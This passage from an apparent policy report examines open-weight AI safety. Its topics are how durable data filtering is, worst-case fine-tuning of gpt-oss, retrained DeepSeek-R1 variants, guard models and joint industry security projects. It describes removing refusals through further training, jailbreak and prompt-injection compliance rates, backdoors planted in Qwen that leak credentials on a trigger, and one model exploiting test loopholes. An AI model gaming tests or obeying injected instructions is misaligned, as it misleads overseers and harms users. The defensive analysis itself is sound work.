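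Even a durable data filter can be undone with more training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset already exists. They also trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out proteins from viruses. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at other tasks. Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance. They estimate that the computing for this cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $15 for one with 650 million, and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion.

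The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their figures leave out the cost of finding data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Hazardous text may be much harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless stand-in they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make. If filtering holds anyone back, it is probably mainly because data and expertise are scarce. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest also controlling access to dangerous biological data, which would give the people who run scientific databases a role in making open models safer.

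### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI instead tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become after release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

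Further training brought gpt-oss's refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. The altered model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On tests that the nonprofit SecureBio helped to run, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

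OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much danger gpt-oss added.

However, a drawback of comparing a model with those already available is that each release may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that these small increases can add up. The result for gpt-oss also can't be assumed to hold for more capable open models released since August 2025.

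The tests raised doubts about OpenAI's data filter too. The company had cut several biology datasets by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. Halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything their filter caught, which may explain why this result seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter may decide whether it works. Casper was a joint lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, so this is not an independent judgement, but it fits both results.

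### Newer and larger models

Most of the controlled experiments use small models. Hossain and colleagues ran a preliminary test on two larger ones and found that the bigger model was no better protected. After harmful training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter relative scored 0.83. Results for refusals at 70 billion parameters are weak evidence about filtering at the scale of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is almost eight times as large.

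Some developers of large open models now accept that they should test their models against tampering. Z.ai's 2025 documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, jointly published the framework by Tse and colleagues. The framework describes worst-case tests under harmful retraining as a necessary step before open release, and data filtering as one of the most durable defences.

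The framework also describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, more users then gained access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights last. This order lets outsiders look for faults while the developer can still correct them for everyone.

### Who could provide the most durable fix

A deploying company, host or university that wanted a filtered version of Qwen would have to train a new model, because filtering has to come before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models, but these were far from competitive with other models of the same size. So outsiders can show that the method works, but they can't easily supply a filtered model that companies would want to use.

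The computing cost is unlikely to deter developers. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues use, the 2.1 million chip-hours that went into the larger gpt-oss model come to about $8.4 million, and 0.83% of that is about $70,000. This estimate excludes staff costs and is rough, because the 0.83% share varies with the amount of data and the size of the model. Mistakes could cost far more. Casper and colleagues note that a filter can remove many harmless documents, and that a developer may discover a bad filter only after a long training run and have to start again.

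The most durable fix known, filtering, depends on the original developer, which earns little or nothing for doing it. A travel agency, for example, has no reason to pay extra for a chatbot that knows nothing about pathogens. But filtering is fairly cheap, so even a modest concern for reputation might persuade a developer to do some of it. That could help explain why six of the ten model families in the 2025 review reported some safety-related selection of data, while none reported tamper-resistant training.

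### Whether an imperfect barrier is worth having

Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make harmful changes sufficiently difficult. This is still a reasonable aim, because many people who might misuse a model lack the skill, data or patience to alter it. A safeguard that stops them could prevent a good deal of harm even if experts can remove it.

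Someone needs to remove a model's safeguards only once because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can publish the altered model for ordinary users to download and run. People have already done this with refusals, publishing many altered versions of gpt-oss. Dangerous knowledge may be different, because a group that spent tens of thousands of dollars collecting hazardous material might prefer to keep the resulting model to itself, although nobody has shown this.

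Researchers could estimate the value of a barrier by giving people of varying skill either a filtered or an unfiltered model, setting them a harmless task that requires similar knowledge, and recording the time and money they spend. The study would have to include the cost of collecting data, which O'Brien and colleagues leave to future work. It should also allow web search. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has directly tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject uses search results as well as one that has it.

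Records of actual misuse would also help show whether most people who misuse open models download copies that others have already altered. If so, a barrier has to stop the few who make those copies, and having to spend $100 on computing is unlikely to stop them.

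## What deploying companies, hosts and outside researchers add, and what they publish

A company that installs an open-weight model can't change the data its developer trained it on, but is still responsible for the model's output to customers. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper advising such companies, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. Scovetta (2026) announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a shared list of risks with matching evaluations and controls.

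### Controls that pass to the deploying company

A company that rents a closed model often gets filters and security monitoring from the provider. Open-weight models often come as files without these controls, and Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a company running one on its own machines may have to supply them itself, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The two companies sort the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types.

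| Stage | What Microsoft and NVIDIA advise the company to do |
|---|---|
| On receiving the model | Use its cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the one originally published, and record a missing signature as an open risk |
| Before deployment | Work out what the model is for, what could go wrong in that use, and what evidence and controls are needed |
| In operation | Filter inputs, moderate outputs, restrict access, limit the rate of requests and keep people in oversight |
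| For as long as the model runs | Watch for new variants, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new kinds of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities |

The deploying company has to do almost all of this work, including checking the file, which the publisher has to sign. Microsoft and NVIDIA prefer filters and access limits for urgent problems because retrained weights may arrive too late to counter a new threat.

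Following the advice on signatures can also lead companies to reject safety fixes. Later changes can weaken a model's safeguards, so a careful company will want the developer's original file. But a university's hardened version is also an altered copy from someone other than the developer. A rule against tampered models will therefore tend to exclude it too, unless the university signs its release and the company has some reason to trust the university.

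Companies have a legal reason to make the models they deploy safer. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley notes that a company hosting its own model may have no promise from a provider to cover its losses if the output is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. The guide recommends human review, documentation and technical safeguards. As in Tsoy's model, a company that may have to pay for accidents has a reason to add safeguards, but no reason to publish them.

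More firms are about to face these costs. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies surveyed by Capgemini planned to use more low-cost open-weight models over the next year. The online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from closed coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. A saving that large would cover a decent safety budget, but there is no public figure for how much of it Revolut spends on safety.

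Microsoft and NVIDIA have a commercial interest in the advice they give, since a bank that follows it and goes ahead may need Microsoft's cloud and NVIDIA's chips. The advice may still be good, and they keep the list of risks on GitHub, where anyone can propose a revision.

### What hosts and hubs keep in their own services

Many companies will never run the largest models on their own machines. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running that model on groups of 64 or more specialised chips. According to a letter discussed in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), customers will usually reach models of this size through a cloud company or other host, even when the weights are public, and the host can then verify users, log their requests and limit how often they make them. This applies much less to a model that fits on a laptop.

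Large hosts sell or supply safety filters. When Microsoft put DeepSeek's R1 on its Azure service in January 2025, it turned on its content filter by default and let customers opt out. Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that customers can use with open or closed models, and charges by the amount of text checked. Both companies offer their filters as a service but do not publish the classifiers.

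Microsoft also scans models before listing them. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* traces the practice to a March 2025 Microsoft post, which covered malware, backdoors and tampering. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

The scanning did not reach every model in the catalogue. Later that month Ng (2025), a Microsoft employee, asked on the company's support forum why one listed model showed no scan and whether that made it unsafe (*When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*). The model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small program that turns sentences into numbers so that search tools can compare them. One forum question is weak evidence, but it suggests that even an employee found it hard to tell which models the company had checked.

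Jeff Boudier, who runs product and growth at Hugging Face, told the French technology site Clubic that the company offers some of its security work for free and charges for the rest. Hugging Face checks every public model for malware and leaked data, using its own tools and outside scanners, including one from the security firm JFrog. It also adopted Safetensors, a file format that can't run hidden code, as the site's standard for storing models. It then handed Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation so that the format's future wouldn't depend on one company.

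The paid part is Nightwatch, a monitoring service that only Enterprise customers can buy. It tracks what a customer's employees do on Hugging Face and sends an alert when something looks wrong. In one published example, an account logged in from Paris, and eight minutes later someone using an IP address in Singapore made a private dataset public. The first outside download came four minutes later. In another example, someone used an access token that appeared to be stolen, from two suspect IP addresses, to read 60 private repositories and copy 22 of them.

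Nightwatch grew out of Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Boudier said the company charges for it because constant monitoring uses an enormous number of tokens, from both open and closed models.

That explanation complicates the second prediction from the open-source studies, that firms withhold fixes that set their product apart. Hugging Face may well like having a feature that rival hubs lack. But every new Nightwatch customer adds to the running costs, whereas each extra user of a free format costs almost nothing. Somebody would have had to pay to run Nightwatch even if Hugging Face had published the code. The service guards accounts and private files, so it does nothing about a public model that gives dangerous answers.

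### Four retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has the clearest public record of outsiders changing a model's weights. Within eight months, Perplexity, Microsoft, a partnership of Huawei and Zhejiang University, and an academic group (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *RealSafe-R1*) had all published retrained versions.

| Version | Publisher | What the publisher changed | What the publisher reported |
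|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Perplexity, February 2025 | Trained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 topics censored in China | R1 answered questions it had avoided and reasoned about as well as before |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft, April 2025 | Trained R1 on 110,000 safety examples and about 350,000 on topics it had avoided or slanted | It answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, with less harmful output than R1 or R1 1776 |
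| RealSafe-R1 | Zhang and colleagues, April 2025 | Trained smaller relatives of R1 on 15,000 examples of reasoning that ends in a refusal where one is due | The models gave fewer harmful answers and kept their reasoning ability |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Huawei and Zhejiang University, September 2025 | Trained R1 to avoid toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content | It blocked nearly 100% of plain attempts and 40% of disguised ones, with under 1% loss of performance |

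The publishers reported all of these results themselves. Huawei's is the most informative because it includes an unfavorable figure. Its model blocks nearly every blunt harmful request but well under half of the disguised ones. This helps a company whose customers mean no harm, but it will not stop anyone who has read a little about how to word a prompt.

The publishers also disagree about what needed fixing. Perplexity saw R1's silence on subjects such as Tiananmen Square as a fault and removed it, while Huawei and Zhejiang University considered political silence part of safety and strengthened it. Microsoft used one round of training to make the model more likely to discuss politics and less likely to help with harmful requests.

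In ordinary software, users would mostly agree on whether a patch fixes a bug. But no maintainer could merge Perplexity's and Huawei's changes into one main version of R1, because the two conflict politically. Chinese rules require public AI services to respect the state's political limits, so DeepSeek could hardly have adopted Perplexity's version for its own service in China.

DeepSeek had more freedom to adopt the rest of Microsoft's work, which dealt with harmful requests, but there is little sign that it did. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models, one of them released four months after Microsoft's version. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.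 As a US government body, the center has a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of test.

The publishers' businesses partly explain why they gave these models away. Microsoft offered its version through Azure, where customers pay for computing, and a version of R1 that is less likely to produce embarrassing answers is easier to sell to customers such as banks. Perplexity sells a search assistant, which needs a model that will discuss Chinese politics. Huawei makes AI chips and used 1,000 of them to train DeepSeek-R1-Safe, so the release also demonstrated its hardware. Zhang and colleagues had an academic incentive to publish papers.

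Anyone can use Microsoft's repaired R1, but the company does not appear to have published most of the data it used for the repair. The 110,000 safety examples came from Tülu 3, a public dataset made by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, but Microsoft developed the other 350,000 examples itself. Anyone who wants to repair R1's successor in the same way has to assemble those again. Academic groups have been more willing to release their training data. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, published about 40,000 safety examples for models that reason step by step.

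### Additions that other people can combine

A user can run only one retrained copy of a model at a time, so the copies compete with one another. Some additions avoid this problem, such as SingGuard-NSFA, a free set of four guard models for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line). According to Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*, its developers started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, in sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

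The guard looks for attacks on the agent, such as instructions hidden in a web page, requests to steal data and commands that would use up computing resources. It also checks the agent's replies for dangerous actions and leaks. Its developers listed 185 kinds of risk. The guard has a slower mode that writes out its reasoning for a human reviewer and a faster mode that takes 45 to 57 milliseconds.

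In the fast mode the model reads the text once and produces a list of numbers, $h$, that summarises it. A small separate classifier, called a head, then turns those numbers into a judgement on one type of risk. In the simplest design, the head for risk $j$ would calculate

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_j\cdot h+b_j)}}$$

where $p_j$ is the estimated probability that the text poses that risk, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the only numbers anyone has to train. The main model stays frozen. A company that wants to cover a new risk therefore trains one more head and plugs it in, and the existing heads go on working exactly as before. The developers found that the system kept to its time limit with tens of thousands of heads.

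This is much closer to open-source software than a retrained R1 is. If a bank published a head that detects attempts to extract account numbers, and a clinic published one for patient records, a third company could run both. Henkel's arrangement, in which bar-goers each pay for a different song, could work under these conditions. All three would still need to use the same frozen model, and the bank would have no obligation to publish its head.

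The heads also work on other guard models. Adding them to Meta's Llama Guard 3 raised its F1 score by 17.6 points on the developers' multilingual test of user requests, and by less than 10 points on the other tests. A company that already uses Llama Guard could add the heads without waiting for Meta. A large gain was to be expected, because the developers ran the tests themselves and trained SingGuard for exactly the threats the tests measure, while Meta built Llama Guard 3 mainly to catch harmful content.

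Outsiders make more progress when the original developer invites them to help. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how Scale, which sells training data and AI services, gave NVIDIA's open Nemotron models further safety training in four of the risk areas that NVIDIA and Microsoft had listed. Scale gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency whose computer network has no outside connection. The analyst makes a routine request for a summary of press reports on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause such an accident, calling it a training exercise. No host sees either request, so a refusal has to come from the model or from a filter the agency runs.

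NVIDIA had reasons to welcome Scale's work, which fed into its Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring and reducing such risks. NVIDIA has also drawn on security companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode have joined a coalition around Nemotron to contribute cybersecurity data and expertise. Veracode's founder hopes that models trained this way will write code with fewer flaws.

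Data given to a developer before training can end up in every copy of the next model, which no derivative of R1 could achieve. So far the arrangement depends on a developer that wants its models widely used, earns its money elsewhere and invites outsiders to contribute. A university or small deploying company with a useful dataset has no equivalent of the public mailing list where Linux programmers submitted their patches.

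### Do many users mean many fixers?

Supporters of open weights often argue that openness itself makes models safer. The July 2026 letter to American policymakers, which Microsoft published, claims that a broad community can examine open models, find their vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve them over time. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* backs the letter and adds that users must be able to understand and secure what they run. According to Cybernews, Mazin Gilbert, who heads the foundation's work on AI agents, told an audience in Lisbon that flaws in open models can be fixed because everyone can see them.

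Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give users more control. He rejected its claims that they make safeguards easier to build and favour defenders, according to El Economista's *Anthropic responde a alianza para impulsar modelos de pesos abiertos* (2026). He wanted mandatory evaluations of the most capable models, open or closed, before release. Anthropic sells closed models, so both sides have a commercial interest in the rules they support.

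The letter's claim about finding faults is well supported. Outsiders have tested open models heavily and published their findings. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker that covers 17 tests of leading models. One test hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads and measures how often the model obeys them within 15 attempts. NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL obeyed 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

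These results are also evidence against the letter, because Gray Swan found open models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. If a large community were repairing open models, the gap would probably be smaller. But closed developers have far more revenue to spend on safety, so openness may not be the cause. Some closed models also did badly, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated on 62.8% of the scenarios in a test of whether models exploit loopholes to score well.

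Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that a company planning to host an open model itself would want to know that the model "has reasonable alignment built in" by default, which suggests that such companies hope someone else has already done that work.

Gilbert's point about visibility applies better to software than to models, because nobody can read billions of weights as a programmer reads code. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to plant a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model ran inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool and encountered the backdoor's trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. The researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice".

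Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, Help Net Security reports. Openness helps researchers look for backdoors because they can scan the weights, which they can't do with a closed model. Microsoft has published research on detecting backdoored open-weight models, along with a practical scanner. But a deploying company has to run the scanner, and it won't look for one if it doesn't know the problem exists.

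The most direct test of whether users repair models is to count what they publish on model hubs. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 repositories of open models that people had modified to weaken or remove their safety behaviour. In tests, 20 of these models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The most active 5% of publishers accounted for more than 60% of the downloads. More than half of the repositories used a file format meant for ordinary home computers.

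By comparison, only a handful of well-known versions have added safeguards. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people who remove refusals advertise it with words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (the name of a common technique for doing it), which makes their models easy to find with a search. A company that adds safety examples while training a customer-service model has no such label and may not mention them. Many of the 8,608 repositories are also copies of the same altered model in different sizes and formats. Their total is equal to less than half of one percent of the 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face study described earlier, so most people who modify models seem to be interested in something else.

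Chae and colleagues recommend a safety card that would record which model a derivative came from, what safety training it had received and how its maker had tested it in use. If hubs required such a card, researchers could count repaired versions as easily as uncensored ones. Until then, they can only guess how many derivatives add safeguards and how often people download them.

Removing a model's refusals is sometimes reasonable, as Hugging Face's trouble with closed models during the July attack suggests. An uncensored model can help a security analyst protect people or help a burglar, and download figures don't distinguish between these uses.

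On this evidence, a model with many users gets many people who find faults and write tools for use alongside it, but not many who fix its weights. Most users can't afford to retrain a large model well, those who can disagree about what to change, and the people who publish altered safety behaviour in large numbers are mostly removing safeguards.

### The fixes that nobody outside can see

This evidence gives some support to both remaining predictions. Hosts keep their filters, and Microsoft kept most of the data behind its retrained R1, as the second prediction implies. But Microsoft also gave the retrained weights to rival hosts, which a firm that treated safety as its main selling point would not have done. R1's behavior was presumably never the reason customers chose Azure.

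The third prediction, that firms publish general fixes and keep tailored ones private, fits the evidence somewhat better. Safetensors, the list of enterprise risks and the SingGuard models are useful to almost anyone, and all are public. Most of the controls that remain private are attached to a particular customer's traffic or accounts. Exceptions include Microsoft's and Amazon's content filters, which are as general as any tool in this section, but which the companies charge for or tie to their hosting.

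However, every published case comes from a technology company, a security firm or a research group. Banks, hospitals, retailers and travel agencies make up most of the deploying companies but hardly appear in the evidence. They may be making no safety fixes, or making hundreds and publishing none. The public record would look the same either way, because a filter on a private server doesn't appear on Hugging Face.

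Henkel and Tins avoided this problem by asking developers what share of their firm's code was public. A model hub shows only the published part, so counting there can't give the share. Someone would have to ask companies that run open-weight models themselves what they have changed to make the model safer, how much of that work another company could use, and what they did with it. Firms that had done nothing might not answer, so a sensible survey would approach companies by name, as Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy did, instead of relying on enthusiasts to volunteer.

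## Joint safety projects: three case reports

Competing companies sometimes build or fund safety tools together, and they publicise this work far more readily than the filters on their own servers. The file format Safetensors, the nonprofit ROOST and the Open Secure AI Alliance are three well-documented cases. They began for different reasons and with different amounts of money, so they help test the fourth prediction from the open-source studies, that companies leave shared upkeep unfunded until an incident and then pay for it jointly.

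### Safetensors

Hugging Face developed Safetensors to replace "pickle" files, which use Python's standard method of saving data and held the weights of many older models. A pickle file can carry hidden code that runs when the file is loaded, so an attacker could upload what looked like a language model and take over the computer of anyone who opened it. Loading a Safetensors file doesn't run any code from the file. The file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and everything after it is numbers.

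An attacker could still have exploited a bug in the loading program. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the image-generator company Stability AI commissioned an audit from the security firm Trail of Bits and published the results in May 2023. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found that the specification was imprecise in places, and that missing checks let someone build a file that other programs would read as a different format. The developers corrected both problems.

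Hugging Face could make Safetensors a default because it ran both the main model hub and Transformers, the library many programmers use to load and save models. It offered publishers converted copies of their models, and in late 2023 Transformers began saving new models in the format unless the user chose otherwise. Safetensors also often loads faster, which gave programmers a reason to accept it even if they didn't care about security. Those who never considered the choice started using it when they updated the library.

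Hugging Face developed the safetensors format before any disaster like Heartbleed had occurred. Programmers had known for years that pickle files were dangerous, and the company had the most to lose if its hub became known for spreading malware. It later transferred the format to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so other companies can now share the upkeep.

Safetensors is probably the most widely used safety fix in this field, but it protects the user's computer and doesn't change the model's answers. The altered Qwen model that leaked credentials when triggered would be just as dangerous in a Safetensors file, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

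### ROOST and its guard models

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is an American charity that launched at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Its founding partners included Google, OpenAI, Discord and the games company Roblox, alongside philanthropic funders. It announced more than $27 million in funding for its first four years. Its founders argued that small platforms lacked the child-safety and moderation tools that large ones had built for themselves. This problem had built up over years, and no single scandal prompted the project.

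The corporate partners have commercial reasons to help. Discord and Roblox have many young users, and a reputation for being unsafe would seriously hurt their business. They probably lose little by sharing a filter, since few people choose a game or a chat service for its moderation software. Discord contributed the rules engine that became Osprey, one of ROOST's two main software projects. The social network Bluesky has adopted Osprey. The other project, Coop, is a tool for people who review reported content.

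ROOST also runs a community around open safety models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two from Roblox: a classifier for personal information and Sentinel. On 6 October 2026 it added PolicyLM-1.7B, made by the content-moderation company Musubi. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) explain in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* that live chat has long relied on classifiers with fixed categories because models that write out an answer take seconds per check. PolicyLM reads the operator's policy and scores several categories between 0 and 1 in one pass, without writing any text. A platform can therefore apply its own rules to game lobby chat as people type.

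ROOST and Musubi published a guide to choosing such models on the same day. It tells operators to ask how accurate a model is on their own policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it runs and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. It also covers cascades, in which a small model checks everything and passes some cases to a larger one. If a check costs $c_s$ on the small model and $c_l$ on the large one, and the small model passes on a share $p$ of the messages, the average cost is

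$$c_s + p\,c_l$$

If the large model costs 20 times as much as the small one and receives a tenth of the messages, the cascade costs 3 units per message, compared with 20 for sending everything to the large model. But the large model never receives a harmful message that the small one has confidently cleared, so a platform has to set the threshold to suit its own content.

Musubi gains publicity from a free model, and ROOST asked users to contribute something in return. The two organisations invited people to a workshop on 27 October to run their own policies through the community's models, see where the models disagreed, and share the findings with the community. Ponak and colleagues explained that no single team's testing covers every platform. Embedded Linux firms published code partly because outsiders' bug reports improved it, and the workshop was meant to create a similar exchange for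 guard models. Users mostly contribute knowledge about thresholds and failures, which a model's maker can use or ignore.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face. In its announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA used the attack as its main argument that defenders need open tools they can inspect and control. Closed models had blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so Hugging Face ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruders.

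The launch had other triggers besides the attack. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* links it to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, gave a political reason at the Open Source Summit in Prague in October. He referred to talk in the White House and Congress of new AI laws and said NVIDIA was trying to "get in front of this conversation", Tech.eu reports. The launch announcement ends with an appeal to policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open models.

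More than 35 organisations joined at the start, and by 4 August there were over 120. Members contribute tools. Neither the launch announcement nor NVIDIA's 4 August update, *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, mentions a shared budget. The table shows some of the contributions listed in the update.

| Member | Contribution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NOOA and OpenShell | Make an AI agent's behaviour easier to trace, and restrict what the agent can see and do |
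| Microsoft | PyRIT and RAMPART | Run automated attacks on AI systems, and turn past failures into repeatable tests |
| Amazon | Cedar | Lets a company set firm limits on what an agent may do |
| Mistral | Shieldstral | Checks text and images against an operator's policy |
| Capital One | VulnHunter | Looks for security flaws in code |
| Visa | Visa Vulnerability Agentic Harness | Helps teams find and repair vulnerabilities |
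| Uber | Parts of its ADR system | Reconstruct what an agent did, from the prompt to the outcome |
| Cognition | A trustworthiness evaluation | Measures risks in models derived from open ones |

Capital One, Visa and Uber are the sort of companies that deploy models but rarely publish safety fixes. These three, however, published software that runs outside a model or checks ordinary code. Uber's system is in real use, handling more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. The published tools are general ones that don't set the firms' products apart, as the studies of embedded Linux would suggest.

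Some of the tools are older than the alliance, so it can't take credit for creating them. Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, for example. The alliance may still help people find such tools and make them work together.

In Prague, Weatherford faced the objection that the alliance was symbolic and that its members wouldn't share with rivals during a commercial race. He accepted that there would "always" be market pressures and that companies would ask whether sharing was best for them. He said success depended on the people taking part, and he cited the number of members as a sign of the alliance's standing. Membership numbers are poor evidence, because a company can join without giving up anything valuable. The published tools are better evidence that the alliance is more than symbolic, but they don't show that members share the work that gives them an edge over rivals.

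Contributors would be asked to do more under the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn those affected, look for controls that repeatedly fail and publish recommendations. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat contributed to the first draft, and the Linux Foundation asked for comments on it in August. Confidentiality would reduce the embarrassment of admitting a failure, but a company that reports one would still help its competitors avoid it.

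The Linux Foundation took over the alliance on 2 September. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the organisations described the foundation as a neutral home for tools and standards. A rival chip maker might reasonably hesitate to contribute to a project that NVIDIA controls, and the move addresses that concern.

The alliance didn't bring in the largest closed developers. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing at the launch, and in October Tech.eu still found none of them on the alliance's website, nor Meta. Asked about OpenAI, Weatherford said that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of companies, and that some organisations "you may not want to be part of this". He did not say that OpenAI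 was in the queue. The Stack reports that Dario Amodei decided to keep Anthropic out because he was concerned that people would turn open-weight models into weapons.

The absent companies still do some joint work. OpenAI and Google helped found ROOST. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for the security of open-source software from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthropic also supports NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, a separate system for restraining AI agents.

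The missing Chinese developers may matter more for open weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on NVIDIA's list of members, although Hugging Face used a Z.ai model in the episode that NVIDIA cites. These developers can download the alliance's public tools, but the alliance has no obvious way to get a fix into the next Qwen or DeepSeek model unless the developer chooses to adopt it.

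### Model Risk Bench

NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench on GitHub on 1 December 2026. It combines a list of enterprise risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft had drawn up with evaluations for those risks and further training to address the weaknesses found. A developer can test a model, train it on the kind of request it handled badly, and retest it to see whether the training helped and whether the model still does its ordinary work. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists Cisco, Hugging Face, Reflection, Scale AI, Inflection AI and Hirundo as contributors of tests, training or ways to detect and reduce risks.

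This is closer to repairing models than most of the alliance's work, and companies have already tried similar training on NVIDIA's models. In October, Alice, a company that supplies examples of attacks and abuse, described two such projects, according to Business News This Week's *Alice Collaborates with Inflection AI and AI21*. Inflection wanted its personal assistant, Pi, to flatter users less and avoid encouraging unhealthy attachment. Alice wrote more than 20 personas, some vulnerable and some manipulative, and used them in long conversations to produce training data for Nemotron 3 Super. Alice reports that the training raised Pi's alignment score by 30%, with unnecessary refusals at 1.6%.

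The other project dealt with instructions that attackers hide in material an agent reads. AI21 trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to recognise these attacks and carry on with its legitimate task, and Alice reports an improvement of 41 points. The fault was serious, since the model had nearly always obeyed such instructions in a separate test by Gray Swan. Alice's figure suggests that further training can reduce it. However, people who download the model from NVIDIA won't get AI21's improvement unless NVIDIA builds it into a new version.

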